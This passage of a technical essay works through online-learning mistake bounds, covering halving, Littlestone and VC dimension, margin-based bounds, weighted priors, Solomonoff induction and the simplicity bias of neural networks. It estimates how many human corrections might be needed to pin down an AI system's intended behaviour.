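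Products of weights can also lower λ. If x is a neuron's incoming weight, y is its outgoing weight and the correct output is zero, the loss may be x²y². Either weight has no effect when the other is zero, and λ is again 1/2. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives a larger example, a low-rank network for which λ is r(200 − r)/2. This formula matches a 100-by-100 matrix with only r independent rows. At r = 5, the matrix has 10,000 entries but only 975 effective parameters.

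The coefficient λ also helps determine how many bits are needed to encode data. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that a code exists for n independent samples from a distribution the model can represent, with an extra length of about λ × log n. This extra length is mostly used to describe the solution precisely enough for the data. They also estimated the coefficient for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Models with larger estimates were generally harder to compress, and for one compression method the relationship was linear over much of training.

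These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer. The exact algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) works only for models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides upper bounds for shallow networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, changes in the estimates coincide with known stages of a transformer's training. Researchers have not yet used the estimates to predict a stage in advance.

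The coefficient cannot replace log2 |H| in the halving bound because it describes the region around one solution, while the bound covers every function that the architecture can compute. Its value can vary widely between solutions of the same architecture. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a small network in which the coefficient for one block of weights differed thirtyfold between two training algorithms. A learner that did not yet know the target would not know which value to use.

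The coefficient also depends on the data. If a parameter affects only inputs that never occur in the data, changing it does not change the loss, so the coefficient does not count it. An adversary in the online protocol can choose those inputs. The same would be true of a parameter that affects behaviour only in a rare emergency.

Even a small coefficient could mean a large number of bits. If only 1% of 7 billion parameters were effective, λ would be 35 million. With 10^12 samples, λ × log2 n would then be about 1.4 billion bits.

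### How far the exponent moves

The table applies the corrections to the network with 7 billion parameters and to Mistral Large 4. The second row assumes that every weight belongs to a layer with the largest symmetry saving above, 1.6%. The last two rows extrapolate from experiments on much smaller models.

| Basis | 7 billion parameters | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 16-bit settings | 1.12 × 10^11 | 1.68 × 10^13 |
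| After a 1.6% saving from symmetries | 1.10 × 10^11 | 1.65 × 10^13 |
| 3.6 stored bits per parameter | 2.5 × 10^10 | 3.8 × 10^12 |
| 2 stored bits per parameter | 1.4 × 10^10 | 2.1 × 10^12 |

The table omits Baldi and Vershynin's formula because it does not reduce the exponent at 16 bits, and the local learning coefficient because it does not count the functions in the class. If the storage figures hold at this scale, the capacity lies between the values in the lower rows and the value in the second, so removing duplicates could reduce the bound by at most a factor of eight.

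At 2 bits per parameter, the bound for the smaller network would still be about 540 times the 26 million preference labels that Liu and colleagues used to train their reward models. If 1.2 billion users each made one correction a week, they would reach that bound in 12 weeks instead of 93. They would reach the bound for Mistral Large 4 in 34 years instead of 270.

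## Could a better algorithm make far fewer mistakes?

Removing duplicate settings still leaves a bound in the billions or trillions, but that bound, log2 |H|, is only what the halving algorithm guarantees. On the class of singletons, the best learner makes at most one mistake, however many functions the class contains. If the functions of a neural network overlap in a similar way, a better algorithm might make far fewer mistakes than the halving bound allows. The limit is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the smallest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

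*How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) points out that researchers know the exact Littlestone dimension of only a handful of natural classes. But for large networks, a lower bound is enough to show how much room there is for improvement.

### Inputs that a class can label in every way

A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of answering yes or no on them, some function in the class gives those answers. The size of the largest set that a class shatters is its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. For example, the class of all 16 ways of answering on four inputs shatters all four, so its VC dimension is 4.

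A shattered set gives a full mistake tree, with the first input at the top, the second input at both nodes of the next level, and so on. An adversary can therefore force a mistake on every input in the set, and

VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log2 |H|.

A learner that randomizes its predictions can't do much better. If the adversary picks each answer by tossing a fair coin, any learner makes an average of m/2 mistakes on m shattered inputs.

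### How many inputs can a network shatter?

For ReLU networks the answer is known almost exactly. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a network with W parameters and L layers lies between

c × W × L × log(W / L) and C × W × L × log W,

where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network.

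This is compatible with the storage bound of bN because Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound depends on weights of unlimited precision. With 7 billion parameters and, say, 32 layers, W × L × log2 W is about 7.3 × 10^12, 65 times the 1.12 × 10^11 bits that the network occupies at 16 bits per parameter.

The proof stores answers in the binary digits of the weights. Suppose the inputs are the cells of a table with n rows and m columns, each filled with an arbitrary yes-or-no answer. The network has one weight for each row, and the digits of that weight are the m answers in the row. Given a row and a column, the first layer selects the row's weight, and later layers extract its digits and output the one for that column. Changing the n weights lets the network reproduce any table, so it shatters all n × m inputs. A deeper network can extract more digits, which is why L appears in the formula.

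A 16-bit weight can store only 16 binary answers. In the simplest version of the construction, a network with 83 layers and 1,000,514 parameters stores a table with a million rows and 16 columns, and an adversary can force 16 million mistakes. The million weights that hold the answers need 16 bits each, so even if the other 514 parameters took 64 bits each, the whole network would occupy 16,032,896 bits. If the network does its intermediate arithmetic exactly, no deterministic learner can guarantee a mistake bound more than about 0.2% below the storage bound for this architecture.

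Language models have a different architecture, but the memorization experiments suggest that they are flexible enough for a similar argument. Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens of 11 bits each and measured about 3.6 stored bits per parameter, or roughly one token for every three parameters. If a transformer with 7 billion parameters could learn any tokens at that rate, an adversary could force about 2.3 billion mistakes by always choosing a token that the learner did not predict. That is 88 times the 26 million preference labels that Liu and colleagues used.

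So a better algorithm can't bring the worst case down to a practical number of mistakes if the target may be any function the network can compute. The adversary's strategy depends on that freedom, since the answers in the table follow no pattern. People who correct an AI system usually have a pattern in mind. A much smaller bound requires an assumption about the target or the inputs.

### Thresholds on a line

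Thresholds with a real-valued cut-off show how much such an assumption can matter. Their VC dimension is 1, because a single input can receive either answer but no threshold gives "yes" on the smaller of two inputs and "no" on the larger. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, even though the class has just one parameter, because an adversary can force mistakes for ever by presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie.

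Finite precision restores a bound. With a 16-bit cut-off the Littlestone dimension is 16, so in this case the storage bound is exact.

Keeping the inputs away from the cut-off has the same effect without any rounding. Suppose the inputs and the cut-off lie between 0 and 1, and every input is at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the cut-off. The learner tracks the interval that must contain the cut-off and predicts as if the cut-off were at the interval's midpoint. Each mistake at least halves the interval, so after M mistakes its length is at most 2^-M. After a mistake, one end of the interval is the input the learner just misclassified. The cut-off is at least γ from that input, so the interval is at least γ long. Therefore M ≤ log2(1/γ). With γ = 0.001, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes.

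A better algorithm may prevent very few mistakes when the class is simple and has no margin. Daga and Ramu worked out the exact Littlestone dimension of intervals, which are functions that output "yes" only between two endpoints. On 100 points there are 5,051 such functions, counting the one that never outputs "yes". The halving algorithm guarantees at most 12 mistakes, and the optimal learner at most 11. The natural method is to wait for the first "yes" and then run a binary search for each endpoint. In the worst case, this method makes one more mistake than the optimal learner for about half of all domain sizes below 100,000, and it never makes more than one extra.

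### A bound without the number of parameters

When the data has a margin, a better algorithm can make far fewer mistakes. The classic example is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It learns a linear classifier, a single threshold neuron with d weights and no bias.

Here x is the input, w is the learner's current weights, and y is the correct answer, either +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". We assume that the correct weights w* have length 1, that no input is longer than R, and that y(w*·x) ≥ γ for every input, where w*·x is the weighted total. Geometrically, every input lies at least γ from the flat boundary between "yes" and "no".

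The perceptron starts with w = 0 and changes w to w + yx after each mistake. The proof in the lecture notes by Kakade, *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, compares how fast w moves towards w* with how fast it grows. Each mistake raises w*·w by y(w*·x), which is at least γ, so after M mistakes w*·w ≥ Mγ. The squared length of w becomes

|w + yx|² = |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|².

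The middle term is never positive after a mistake, because w·x had the wrong sign or was zero. The last term is at most R². After M mistakes, then, |w|² ≤ MR². Since w* has length 1, w*·w can't exceed |w|, and

Mγ ≤ w*·w ≤ |w| ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

The perceptron's mistake bound does not depend on the number of weights. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whether it has a thousand weights or a billion. Kakade also applies halving to this problem, after rounding the weights finely enough to preserve half the margin. For d weights, that gives a bound of about d × log2(4dR/γ) mistakes, which is 15,300 for a thousand weights and 35 billion for a billion.

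The perceptron bound is consistent with the VC lower bound because a large shattered set leaves only a small margin. If d inputs each have a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, a linear classifier can label them in every possible way by giving each weight the sign of the required answer. But if the weight vector has length 1, the largest margin it can achieve on all d inputs is 1/√d, which makes the perceptron bound exactly d. An adversary can force a million mistakes this way only if the margin is as small as 0.001.

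### Margins in networks with hidden layers

In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) looked for similar guarantees for networks with hidden layers. Their neurons use the sign activation, a threshold that outputs +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. The inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin in d dimensions, and the target can be a network of any size. The margin γ1 is the smallest distance between an input in the sequence and the boundary of a neuron in the first hidden layer.

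These boundaries cut the space into regions. Two inputs in the same region produce the same outputs in the first layer, so the network gives them the same answer. The learner therefore has to find the boundaries and then the answer for each region where inputs occur.

The margin limits how many such regions there can be. If we choose one input from each, any two of these points have a boundary between them, and every boundary stays at least γ1 away from all of the points. Such a set of points is called a totally separable packing. Let TS(d, γ) be the largest number of points in such a packing with margin γ. Then at most TS(d, γ1) regions contain inputs. Daniely and colleagues also prove that the target needs at most TS(d, γ1) of its first-layer neurons to answer correctly.

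A perceptron could learn each neuron's boundary with at most 1/γ1² mistakes if it received that neuron's correct output. But the learner sees only the network's final answer. It gets round this with a vote over a very long list of experts, each of which commits in advance to a guess about when each perceptron should update. Even the best expert makes some mistakes, so the vote halves the weight of experts that go wrong instead of removing them. It makes at most 3(E + log2 n) mistakes, where n is the number of experts and E is the number of mistakes the best one makes. The total is of the order of

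TS(d, γ1) / γ1²,

up to logarithmic factors.

No learner can do much better in general. Daniely and colleagues show that networks can label a totally separable packing in every way, so an adversary can force a mistake on each of its points. For example, a 100-dimensional cube has 2^100 corners. If their coordinates are all 0.1 or −0.1, each corner is at distance 1 from the centre. The 100 planes on which one coordinate is zero separate every pair of corners, and each plane is 0.1 from every corner. With a margin of 0.1, an adversary can therefore force about 1.3 × 10^30 mistakes, whereas a single perceptron makes at most 100 at the same margin.

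Daniely and colleagues prove that TS(d, γ) is between d and (1.5/γ)^d for margins γ up to 1/2. They also prove an exponential lower bound, but only for small margins, up to about 1/(2√d). The targets that force exponentially many mistakes may also need an extremely large number of neurons. For a network of fixed size and precision, the bound of bN still holds, so a margin-based bound is useful only if it is lower than bN.

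### Few relevant directions, or a margin at every neuron

Daniely and colleagues give two stronger assumptions under which the dependence on d disappears. One is the multi-index model, in which the answer depends on only k weighted sums of the inputs. For example, a lending rule might combine a thousand figures about an applicant into five scores and decide from those scores alone. Even though the learner does not know these sums in advance, TS(k, γ1) replaces TS(d, γ1) in its mistake bound, which is then at most of order (1.5/γ1)^k / γ1².

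The other assumption is that every neuron in every layer has a margin of at least γ. A neuron's total then works like a vote that is never close, so a sample of the neurons in the previous layer gives the same result, just as a small poll can call a lopsided election. A sample of about 1/γ^4 neurons is enough. Repeating the argument backwards through L hidden layers leaves about 1/γ^(4L) neurons in the first layer, and a perceptron can learn each with 1/γ² mistakes. For a set Y of possible answers, the bound is of the order of

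log |Y| / γ^(4L + 2).

The table gives the values of both formulas for two possible answers, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Margin 0.5 | Margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 relevant directions | 970 | 7.6 × 10^7 |
| 8 relevant directions | 26,000 | 2.6 × 10^11 |
| 3 hidden layers, margin at every neuron | 16,000 | 10^14 |
| 32 hidden layers, margin at every neuron | 1.4 × 10^39 | 10^130 |

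With five relevant directions and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a bound of about 10^8 mistakes, far below the storage bound of 1.12 × 10^11 for a network with 7 billion parameters. With eight directions, the result exceeds the storage bound. With three hidden layers at the same margin, it is 10^14, more than the storage bound even for Mistral Large 4. Only the wide margin of 0.5 brings the bound for a shallow network down to thousands.

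The figure of 7.6 × 10^7 omits a factor of 16 and a logarithm that appear in the proof for the multi-index model. Including them raises it to about 3.2 × 10^10. The learner must also be given the margin in advance. Daniely and colleagues give a version that doesn't need the margin, but its mistake bound is on the order of the fourth power of the original, so 10^8 becomes 10^32.

### How far the theorems are from real systems

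Modern language models do not use sign activations. Daniely and colleagues argue that their results carry over to any activation that agrees with the sign function outside the margin, but ReLU does not, since its output keeps growing with its input. They have no result for transformers, whose attention layers work differently from the layers of the networks in the theorems.

It is also hard to know whether a real network has a useful margin. The margin assumption must hold for every input in the sequence, so the guarantee depends on the smallest margin across those inputs. In its strongest version, the assumption must also hold at every neuron. A network with millions of neurons probably has some that come close to a tie on some input, and an adversary who chooses the inputs can look for such an input.

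The learner is also far too slow to run. If the target has g important neurons, it tracks more than g^g experts, which is over 10 billion for just 10 such neurons. Daniely and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve similar bounds.

All these mistake bounds assume realizability, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters fits the data perfectly. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025), in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, give predicting clicks on advertisements as an example where no setting does. For two possible answers, they cite a bound of about 4.4 × (D + η) mistakes, where D is the Littlestone dimension and η is the number of inputs on which the best hypothesis is wrong, so the bound keeps growing if η does. Daniely and colleagues let the adversary falsify some of the answers and limit the extra mistakes to about √(MT) over T rounds, where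 M is the mistake bound without false answers. With M = 10^8 and a trillion rounds, this allows 10 billion extra mistakes, an average of one every 100 rounds.

### Answers that take many steps

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) bring the theory closer to how language models produce text. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they study functions that generate one token at a time, adding each to the input for the next. The last token after a fixed number of steps is the answer, and the learner makes a mistake if it predicts that token wrongly.

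If the learner then sees every intermediate token, the mistake bound is at most the Littlestone dimension D of the function that picks a single token, however long the output is. If it sees only the final token, the bound is at most of the order of D × log(D × S) for S steps, and for some classes the number of mistakes must grow with log S. Seeing the intermediate tokens can therefore lower the bound, but it does not reduce D. For a network of fixed precision, bN remains an upper bound in both cases, because running the network for more steps does not increase the number of functions it can compute.

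Doron-Arad and colleagues also show that the optimal bound for a linear threshold function of the last d binary tokens is on the order of d² mistakes, for outputs of any length, with or without the intermediate tokens. Such a function has a capacity of at most about d² bits, so even the best algorithm can improve on halving by no more than a constant factor. For d = 4,096, d² is about 17 million, far more than the 65,552 bits that the weights and bias would occupy at 16 bits each. As with thresholds on a line, the larger figure depends on weights of unlimited precision.

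## What does a prior over hypotheses change?

The halving algorithm gives every function in the class one vote, so a function that follows no pattern counts as much as one that follows a simple rule. People who correct an AI system rarely think the two are equally likely to be the target. A prior expresses such expectations by giving each hypothesis a prior weight, its share of belief before any data, with the weights summing to at most 1. The mistake bound then depends on the target's weight instead of the number of hypotheses.

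### The weighted vote

The learner adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses behind each answer and predicts the answer with the largest total. After each round it discards the hypotheses that were wrong. The surviving weight starts at no more than 1. If the prediction is wrong, the correct answer had at most half of the surviving weight behind it, so each mistake at least halves the total. But the target always survives, so the total never falls below the target's own weight w. After M mistakes,

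w ≤ 1 / 2^M, and therefore M ≤ log2(1/w).

With equal weights, w is 1/|H| and the bound is again log2 |H|. The bound is logarithmic only if the learner is allowed to make these mistakes. A learner that must ask for the answer instead may need about 1/w questions.

Suppose five hypotheses have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The learner makes at most one mistake if the first is the target, two if it is the second, three if it is the third, and four if it is either of the last two. With equal weights, it would make at most two mistakes whichever hypothesis was the target. The prior lowers this limit by one for the first hypothesis, but raises it by one for the third and by two for the last two.

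The weighted vote also gives a finite mistake bound for infinite lists, for which log2 |H| is infinite. Hutter gives hypothesis number i the weight 1/(i + 1)². These weights sum to about 0.64, and the learner makes at most 2 × log2(i + 1) mistakes if hypothesis i is true. The bound is about 40 mistakes for the millionth hypothesis, compared with up to 999,999 for a learner that tries the hypotheses in order. For the trillionth, it is about 80.

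These weights help only if the target comes early in the list. In an arbitrary ordering of the 2^(1.12 × 10^11) settings of the 7-billion-parameter network, nearly all come so late that their mistake bound is about 2.24 × 10^11, twice the bound with equal weights.

### Weights from description lengths

A code gives each hypothesis its own string of bits. Suppose that no string is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. Then a hypothesis with a k-bit string can have a weight of 2^-k, and the weights will sum to at most 1. To see why, imagine producing bits by tossing a coin. The tosses start with a particular k-bit string with probability 2^-k, and they can't start with two different strings from the code, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With w = 2^-k, the mistake bound is simply

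M ≤ k.

The learner makes at most one mistake for each bit in the target's description. If a 1,000-byte program could describe the intended behaviour, the learner would make at most 8,000 mistakes.

The storage bound of bN is the special case in which the code lists a network's parameters one by one. A prior can also cover networks of every size at once. Suppose there is one architecture for each number of parameters N, with 16 bits per parameter. If networks of size N share a total weight of 1/(N + 1)² equally, each has a bound of

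16N + 2 × log2(N + 1).

The mistake bound now depends on the size of the smallest network that computes the target, not the size of the largest network in the class. If a network with 1,000 parameters can compute the target, the learner makes at most 16,019 mistakes, even though the class also contains networks with trillions of parameters. If the target needs 7 billion parameters, not knowing the size in advance adds about 65 mistakes to the bound of 112 billion.

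### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff extended this idea by using all computer programs as hypotheses. His method gives a probability to each possible next symbol in a sequence. Let S(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the sequence x, where a program of k bits has weight 2^-k. The probability that symbol a comes next is S(xa) / S(x).

Log loss is one way to score such a predictor. If it gave probability p to the symbol that came next, its loss is log2(1/p), which is 0 bits for p = 1, 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 2 bits for p = 1/4. Adding the losses amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and everything in that product cancels except the first and last values of S. If some k-bit program prints the sequence, S never falls below 2^-k, because it always includes that program's weight. The total loss is therefore at most k bits, however long the sequence is.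 Someone who always guesses the most likely symbol can be wrong only when the true symbol had probability at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore adds at least one bit to the loss, so they make at most k mistakes.

Probabilities also help with data that no single function fits, such as ordinary text. Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, and let K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length of the shortest program for it. Hutter gives Solomonoff's bound for this case. On each round, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of every symbol, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over all rounds is at most

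K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant.

For a distribution with a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693 plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of rounds in which the predictor is off by more than 0.1 on any symbol is at most 69,300.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a related result that holds for any data sequence. A weighted mixture of predictors has a total log loss at most log2(1/w) bits higher than that of any single predictor with weight w, because the mixture always gives a sequence at least w times the probability that the single predictor gives it. A mixture can therefore do well without containing the true hypothesis, but if even its best predictor keeps incurring loss, the mixture may too.

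### Why nobody can run it

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that dates back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. Suppose a computable predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Another program could then run it and, at each step, output a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it fails on that sequence. Therefore, no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.

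People can approximate Solomonoff's method by limiting how long each program runs. Hutter considers the ideal a "gold standard" for practitioners to aim at. Sterkenburg objects that every computable approximation loses the universal guarantee, which was the reason for choosing the ideal. He adds that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of programming language, so the advice to approximate the ideal gives little guidance.

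This problem does not arise for a network of fixed size and precision, because it has finitely many possible settings and a computer could in principle run a weighted vote over all of them.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program from one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter takes c bits, changing the language raises the mistake bound by at most c. An interpreter of a million bits would hardly affect a bound of 112 billion, but it could raise a bound of 8,000 to 1,008,000.

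Hutter argues that any reasonable language works when there is a lot of data, but accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler. Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, the difference in complexity between two languages can be as large as one likes. For example, someone could design a language in which the single bit 0 means "do what people intend" and every other program starts with 1. In this language the bound for the intended behaviour is one mistake. But the language's interpreter must contain a full description of the intended behaviour, and a designer who could write that would not need to train the system by correcting it.

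Hutter suggests putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that new descriptions can refer to it. This shortens the description of any target that builds on that knowledge.

### No prior favours every target

At most 2^k hypotheses can have a weight of 2^-k or more, because otherwise the weights would sum to more than 1. For example, at most 2^(26 million) functions can have a bound as low as 26 million mistakes, one for each of Liu and colleagues' preference labels. By the lowest estimate from the memorization experiments, a network with 7 billion parameters can compute about 2^(14 billion) functions. Under any prior, at most one in 2^(13.9 billion) of those functions can have a bound that low.

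The limit applies to every deterministic learner, with or without a prior. In the earlier example of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions on four inputs, if the learner sees the inputs in a fixed order, any pattern of right and wrong predictions, such as "right, wrong, right, right", determines the correct answers and so belongs to exactly one function. The learner therefore makes no mistakes on one function, one mistake on four, two on six, three on four and four on one. A prior can change which functions the learner predicts with few mistakes, but the average over all 16 is always two.

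Hutter makes the same point about Solomonoff's predictor. For most targets, a number of errors proportional to the target's complexity is unavoidable, and no other choice of weights would give significantly better bounds.

A prior makes the bound small only if the intended behaviour has a short description in the chosen code. An instruction such as "don't delete files without permission" is short in English, but the description has to determine what the system does on every input, including those where it is unclear what counts as permission. Researchers can get some evidence on whether such descriptions take thousands or billions of bits by compressing trained networks and changes to their behaviour.

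### A finite bound for each target

In an infinite class, the bound may be finite for every target even though no single number covers all targets. With the weights 1/(i + 1)², for example, the bound keeps growing as i increases. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, identified exactly which classes allow such a non-uniform bound, which may depend on the target but not on the inputs. The adversary in this setting must fix the target before the first round.

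The condition for a finite mistake bound on each hypothesis is that the class can be divided into a list of subclasses H1, H2, H3 and so on, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. Any class whose hypotheses can be listed qualifies, because each hypothesis can be its own subclass. For example, the class of thresholds with rational cut-offs between 0 and 1 has infinite Littlestone dimension, but the cut-offs can be listed, so each threshold has a finite bound. No list contains all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and for thresholds with real cut-offs an adversary can force endless mistakes even with a fixed target.

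Lu's learner runs Littlestone's optimal algorithm on every subclass and counts the mistakes each copy would have made. Each copy's score is this count plus its subclass's place in the list, and on each round the learner follows the copy with the lowest score. Suppose the target is in subclass k, which has dimension d. The score of that subclass's copy never exceeds d + k. The learner therefore follows only copies among the first d + k and makes at most d + k mistakes with each, for a total of at most (d + k)². With d = 10 and k = 5, the bound is 225.

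This method shows that a finite bound exists, but the bound can be much larger than necessary. If every hypothesis is its own subclass, so that d = 0, the bound for the millionth hypothesis is a trillion mistakes, while a weighted vote makes about 40. Larger subclasses put the target closer to the front of the list but usually have a higher dimension.

Lu also proves that the condition stays the same if the inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, so assuming random inputs does not make any more classes learnable in this sense.

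A non-uniform bound has a serious drawback for safety. It depends on the target, which the learner doesn't know, so nobody can calculate in advance how many mistakes to expect. A developer would need a separate reason to believe the target comes early in the list.

### When many answers are valid

The bounds so far assume one correct answer for each input, but a request to a language model usually has many acceptable answers. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) studies a task in which each hypothesis is a "language", an infinite set of valid strings. In each round, the generator outputs a string it has not yet seen as an example, and then an adversary shows it a new string from the target language. An output outside that language is a mistake, but nobody tells the generator when it has made one.

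The algorithm outputs the string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. When the valid example arrives, the algorithm drops every language that does not contain it. It then doubles the weight of each remaining language that does not contain the output, because the output was a mistake if one of them is the target.

The output had at least as much support as the example, so the languages that contain the output but not the example weigh at least as much as those that contain the example but not the output. The generator drops the first group and doubles the weight of the second, so the total weight can't grow. The target's weight starts at w and doubles with each mistake, but it can't exceed the initial total W, so there are at most log2(W/w) mistakes. In the ordinary vote, the total shrinks towards the target's weight instead.

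For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues use the weights 1/i² and consider only the first 2^t languages in round t. The i-th language then has a bound of

3 × log2 i + log2(π²/6),

or about 60 mistakes for the millionth. Two of the three logarithms come from the weights, and the third comes from the rounds before the algorithm starts to consider language i.

An algorithm that makes few mistakes may make its last one late. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list of languages for which any algorithm that matches the best earlier guarantee on the time of the last mistake must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i.

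The task is also easier than answering requests, because any new valid string counts as correct. A generator could satisfy the bound with strings from only a small part of the language, whereas a chat model has to answer its user's question.

### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

A neural network's architecture implies a prior, even though nobody writes one down. Picking the parameters at random gives each function a probability equal to the share of parameter settings that compute it. Accounting for duplicate settings hardly reduced the bound based on the number of different functions. Duplicates matter much more under this prior, because some functions may have vastly more settings than others.

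Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured these probabilities in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of the function in place r of the ranking closely followed

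1 / (r × ln 2^128), which is about 1 / (89r).

They extrapolated this formula to the whole ranking, which gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. With these probabilities as weights, a vote would make at most 6 mistakes if the most common function is correct and 26 if the millionth most common is, compared with 128 under equal weights. The bound for the rarest functions is 134, so this prior also improves the bound for some functions and worsens it for others.

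The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, based on how well a standard compression method shortens a function's list of answers. Drawing on earlier work in algorithmic information theory, they argue that a function of complexity K has a probability of at most 2^(-aK + b), where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. This inequality ensures that complex functions get little weight, but some simple functions may get little weight too. Sampling from a larger image network on 1,000 photographs showed a similar relationship between probability and complexity.

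Some of the bias is towards functions that give the same answer on almost all inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, this bias gets stronger with each added ReLU layer.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, a later paper from the same group, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) accurately predicted which functions trained networks arrived at by combining the prior of an untrained network with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. They found that the bias towards simple functions exactly offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions with complexity. This is about as much as the counting limit allows, since 2^k functions with a weight of 2^-k each would use up all the weight.

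Training methods may add their own simplicity bias. Developers often penalize large weights during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents the smallest total weight size a network needs to compute a function as a strong prior for short programs. But the result is about the smallest possible weights, which ordinary training may not find.

### Is training a draw from this prior?

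A large network can't take a vote over all its functions, but random sampling would do just as well on average. Suppose that after every correction, developers drew a new network from the surviving functions in proportion to their weights. If a fraction p of the surviving weight is wrong about the next input, the new network makes a mistake with probability p, and the correction then removes the same fraction. Because p is at most ln(1/(1 − p)), the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(1/w), about 0.69 times the bound for the vote. This bound requires the adversary to choose each input without knowing which network the developers drew.

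Whether this applies to real systems depends on how closely training resembles such a draw. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment until they fitted the training data perfectly. They then counted how often the networks produced each set of labels for the same test examples, such as handwritten digits or film reviews. These frequencies correlated closely with the estimated probabilities for random networks that fit the same data, which varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the architecture, while the optimizer and batch size have smaller effects.

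The match was tested only on tasks with two possible answers. Two networks counted as the same function whenever they agreed on the test examples, even if they differed elsewhere, so the experiments provide no evidence about inputs unlike the test examples, which an adversary could choose. The probabilities for random networks also came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences between trained and sampled networks of finite width.

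Theory supports the comparison only under special conditions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like a standard sampling method if the noise in its steps were the same everywhere, equally strong in all directions, and of the right overall strength. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) finds that SGD with a constant step size can approximate the right distribution if its parameters are set appropriately, but the analysis describes movement around a single optimum, not a choice among all the functions in a class. Developers also usually continue training from the current parameters after a correction, whereas the bound of ln(1/w) needs a fresh draw each time.

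Philosophers of science have questioned how much a simplicity prior explains. Sterkenburg's *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well on new data. It argues that appealing to a simplicity prior resembles the older use of Occam's razor in learning theory but leaves an explanatory gap. Sterkenburg finds the match with a compression method interesting, but sees no reason to treat the network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. Every computable predictor favours functions that are short in some code, so we still need to know which data this particular preference suits.

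For alignment, the relevant data are people's corrections, and nobody knows how much weight a large language model's architecture gives to the behaviour those people intend. A preference for simplicity may even favour the wrong function. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution that appears to solve a hard problem is probably using superficial features that will stop working in other circumstances. It suggests checking for such shortcuts with a small network, since a dataset that a very limited network can master probably contains one.

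Suppose the intended behaviour takes a million bits to describe, and a shortcut that matches it on every training input takes 1,000 bits. The shortcut has 2^999,000 times as much weight as the intended behaviour, and no training input can change that ratio. The first input on which they differ may come only after deployment. One correction removes this shortcut, but other shortcuts that match the training data may also outweigh the intended behaviour. The bound allows up to a million mistakes before the learner has eliminated them all.

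## How many bits describe a trained network or a change to its behaviour?

A learner that takes a weighted vote makes at most one mistake for each bit in the target's description. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every network, but the length of any code that reproduces a network is an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. If the learner sets its voting weights from the code before the corrections begin, the code's length also limits its mistakes. Researchers find such codes by compressing either a network's trained weights or the training that produced them.

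### Compressing the weights

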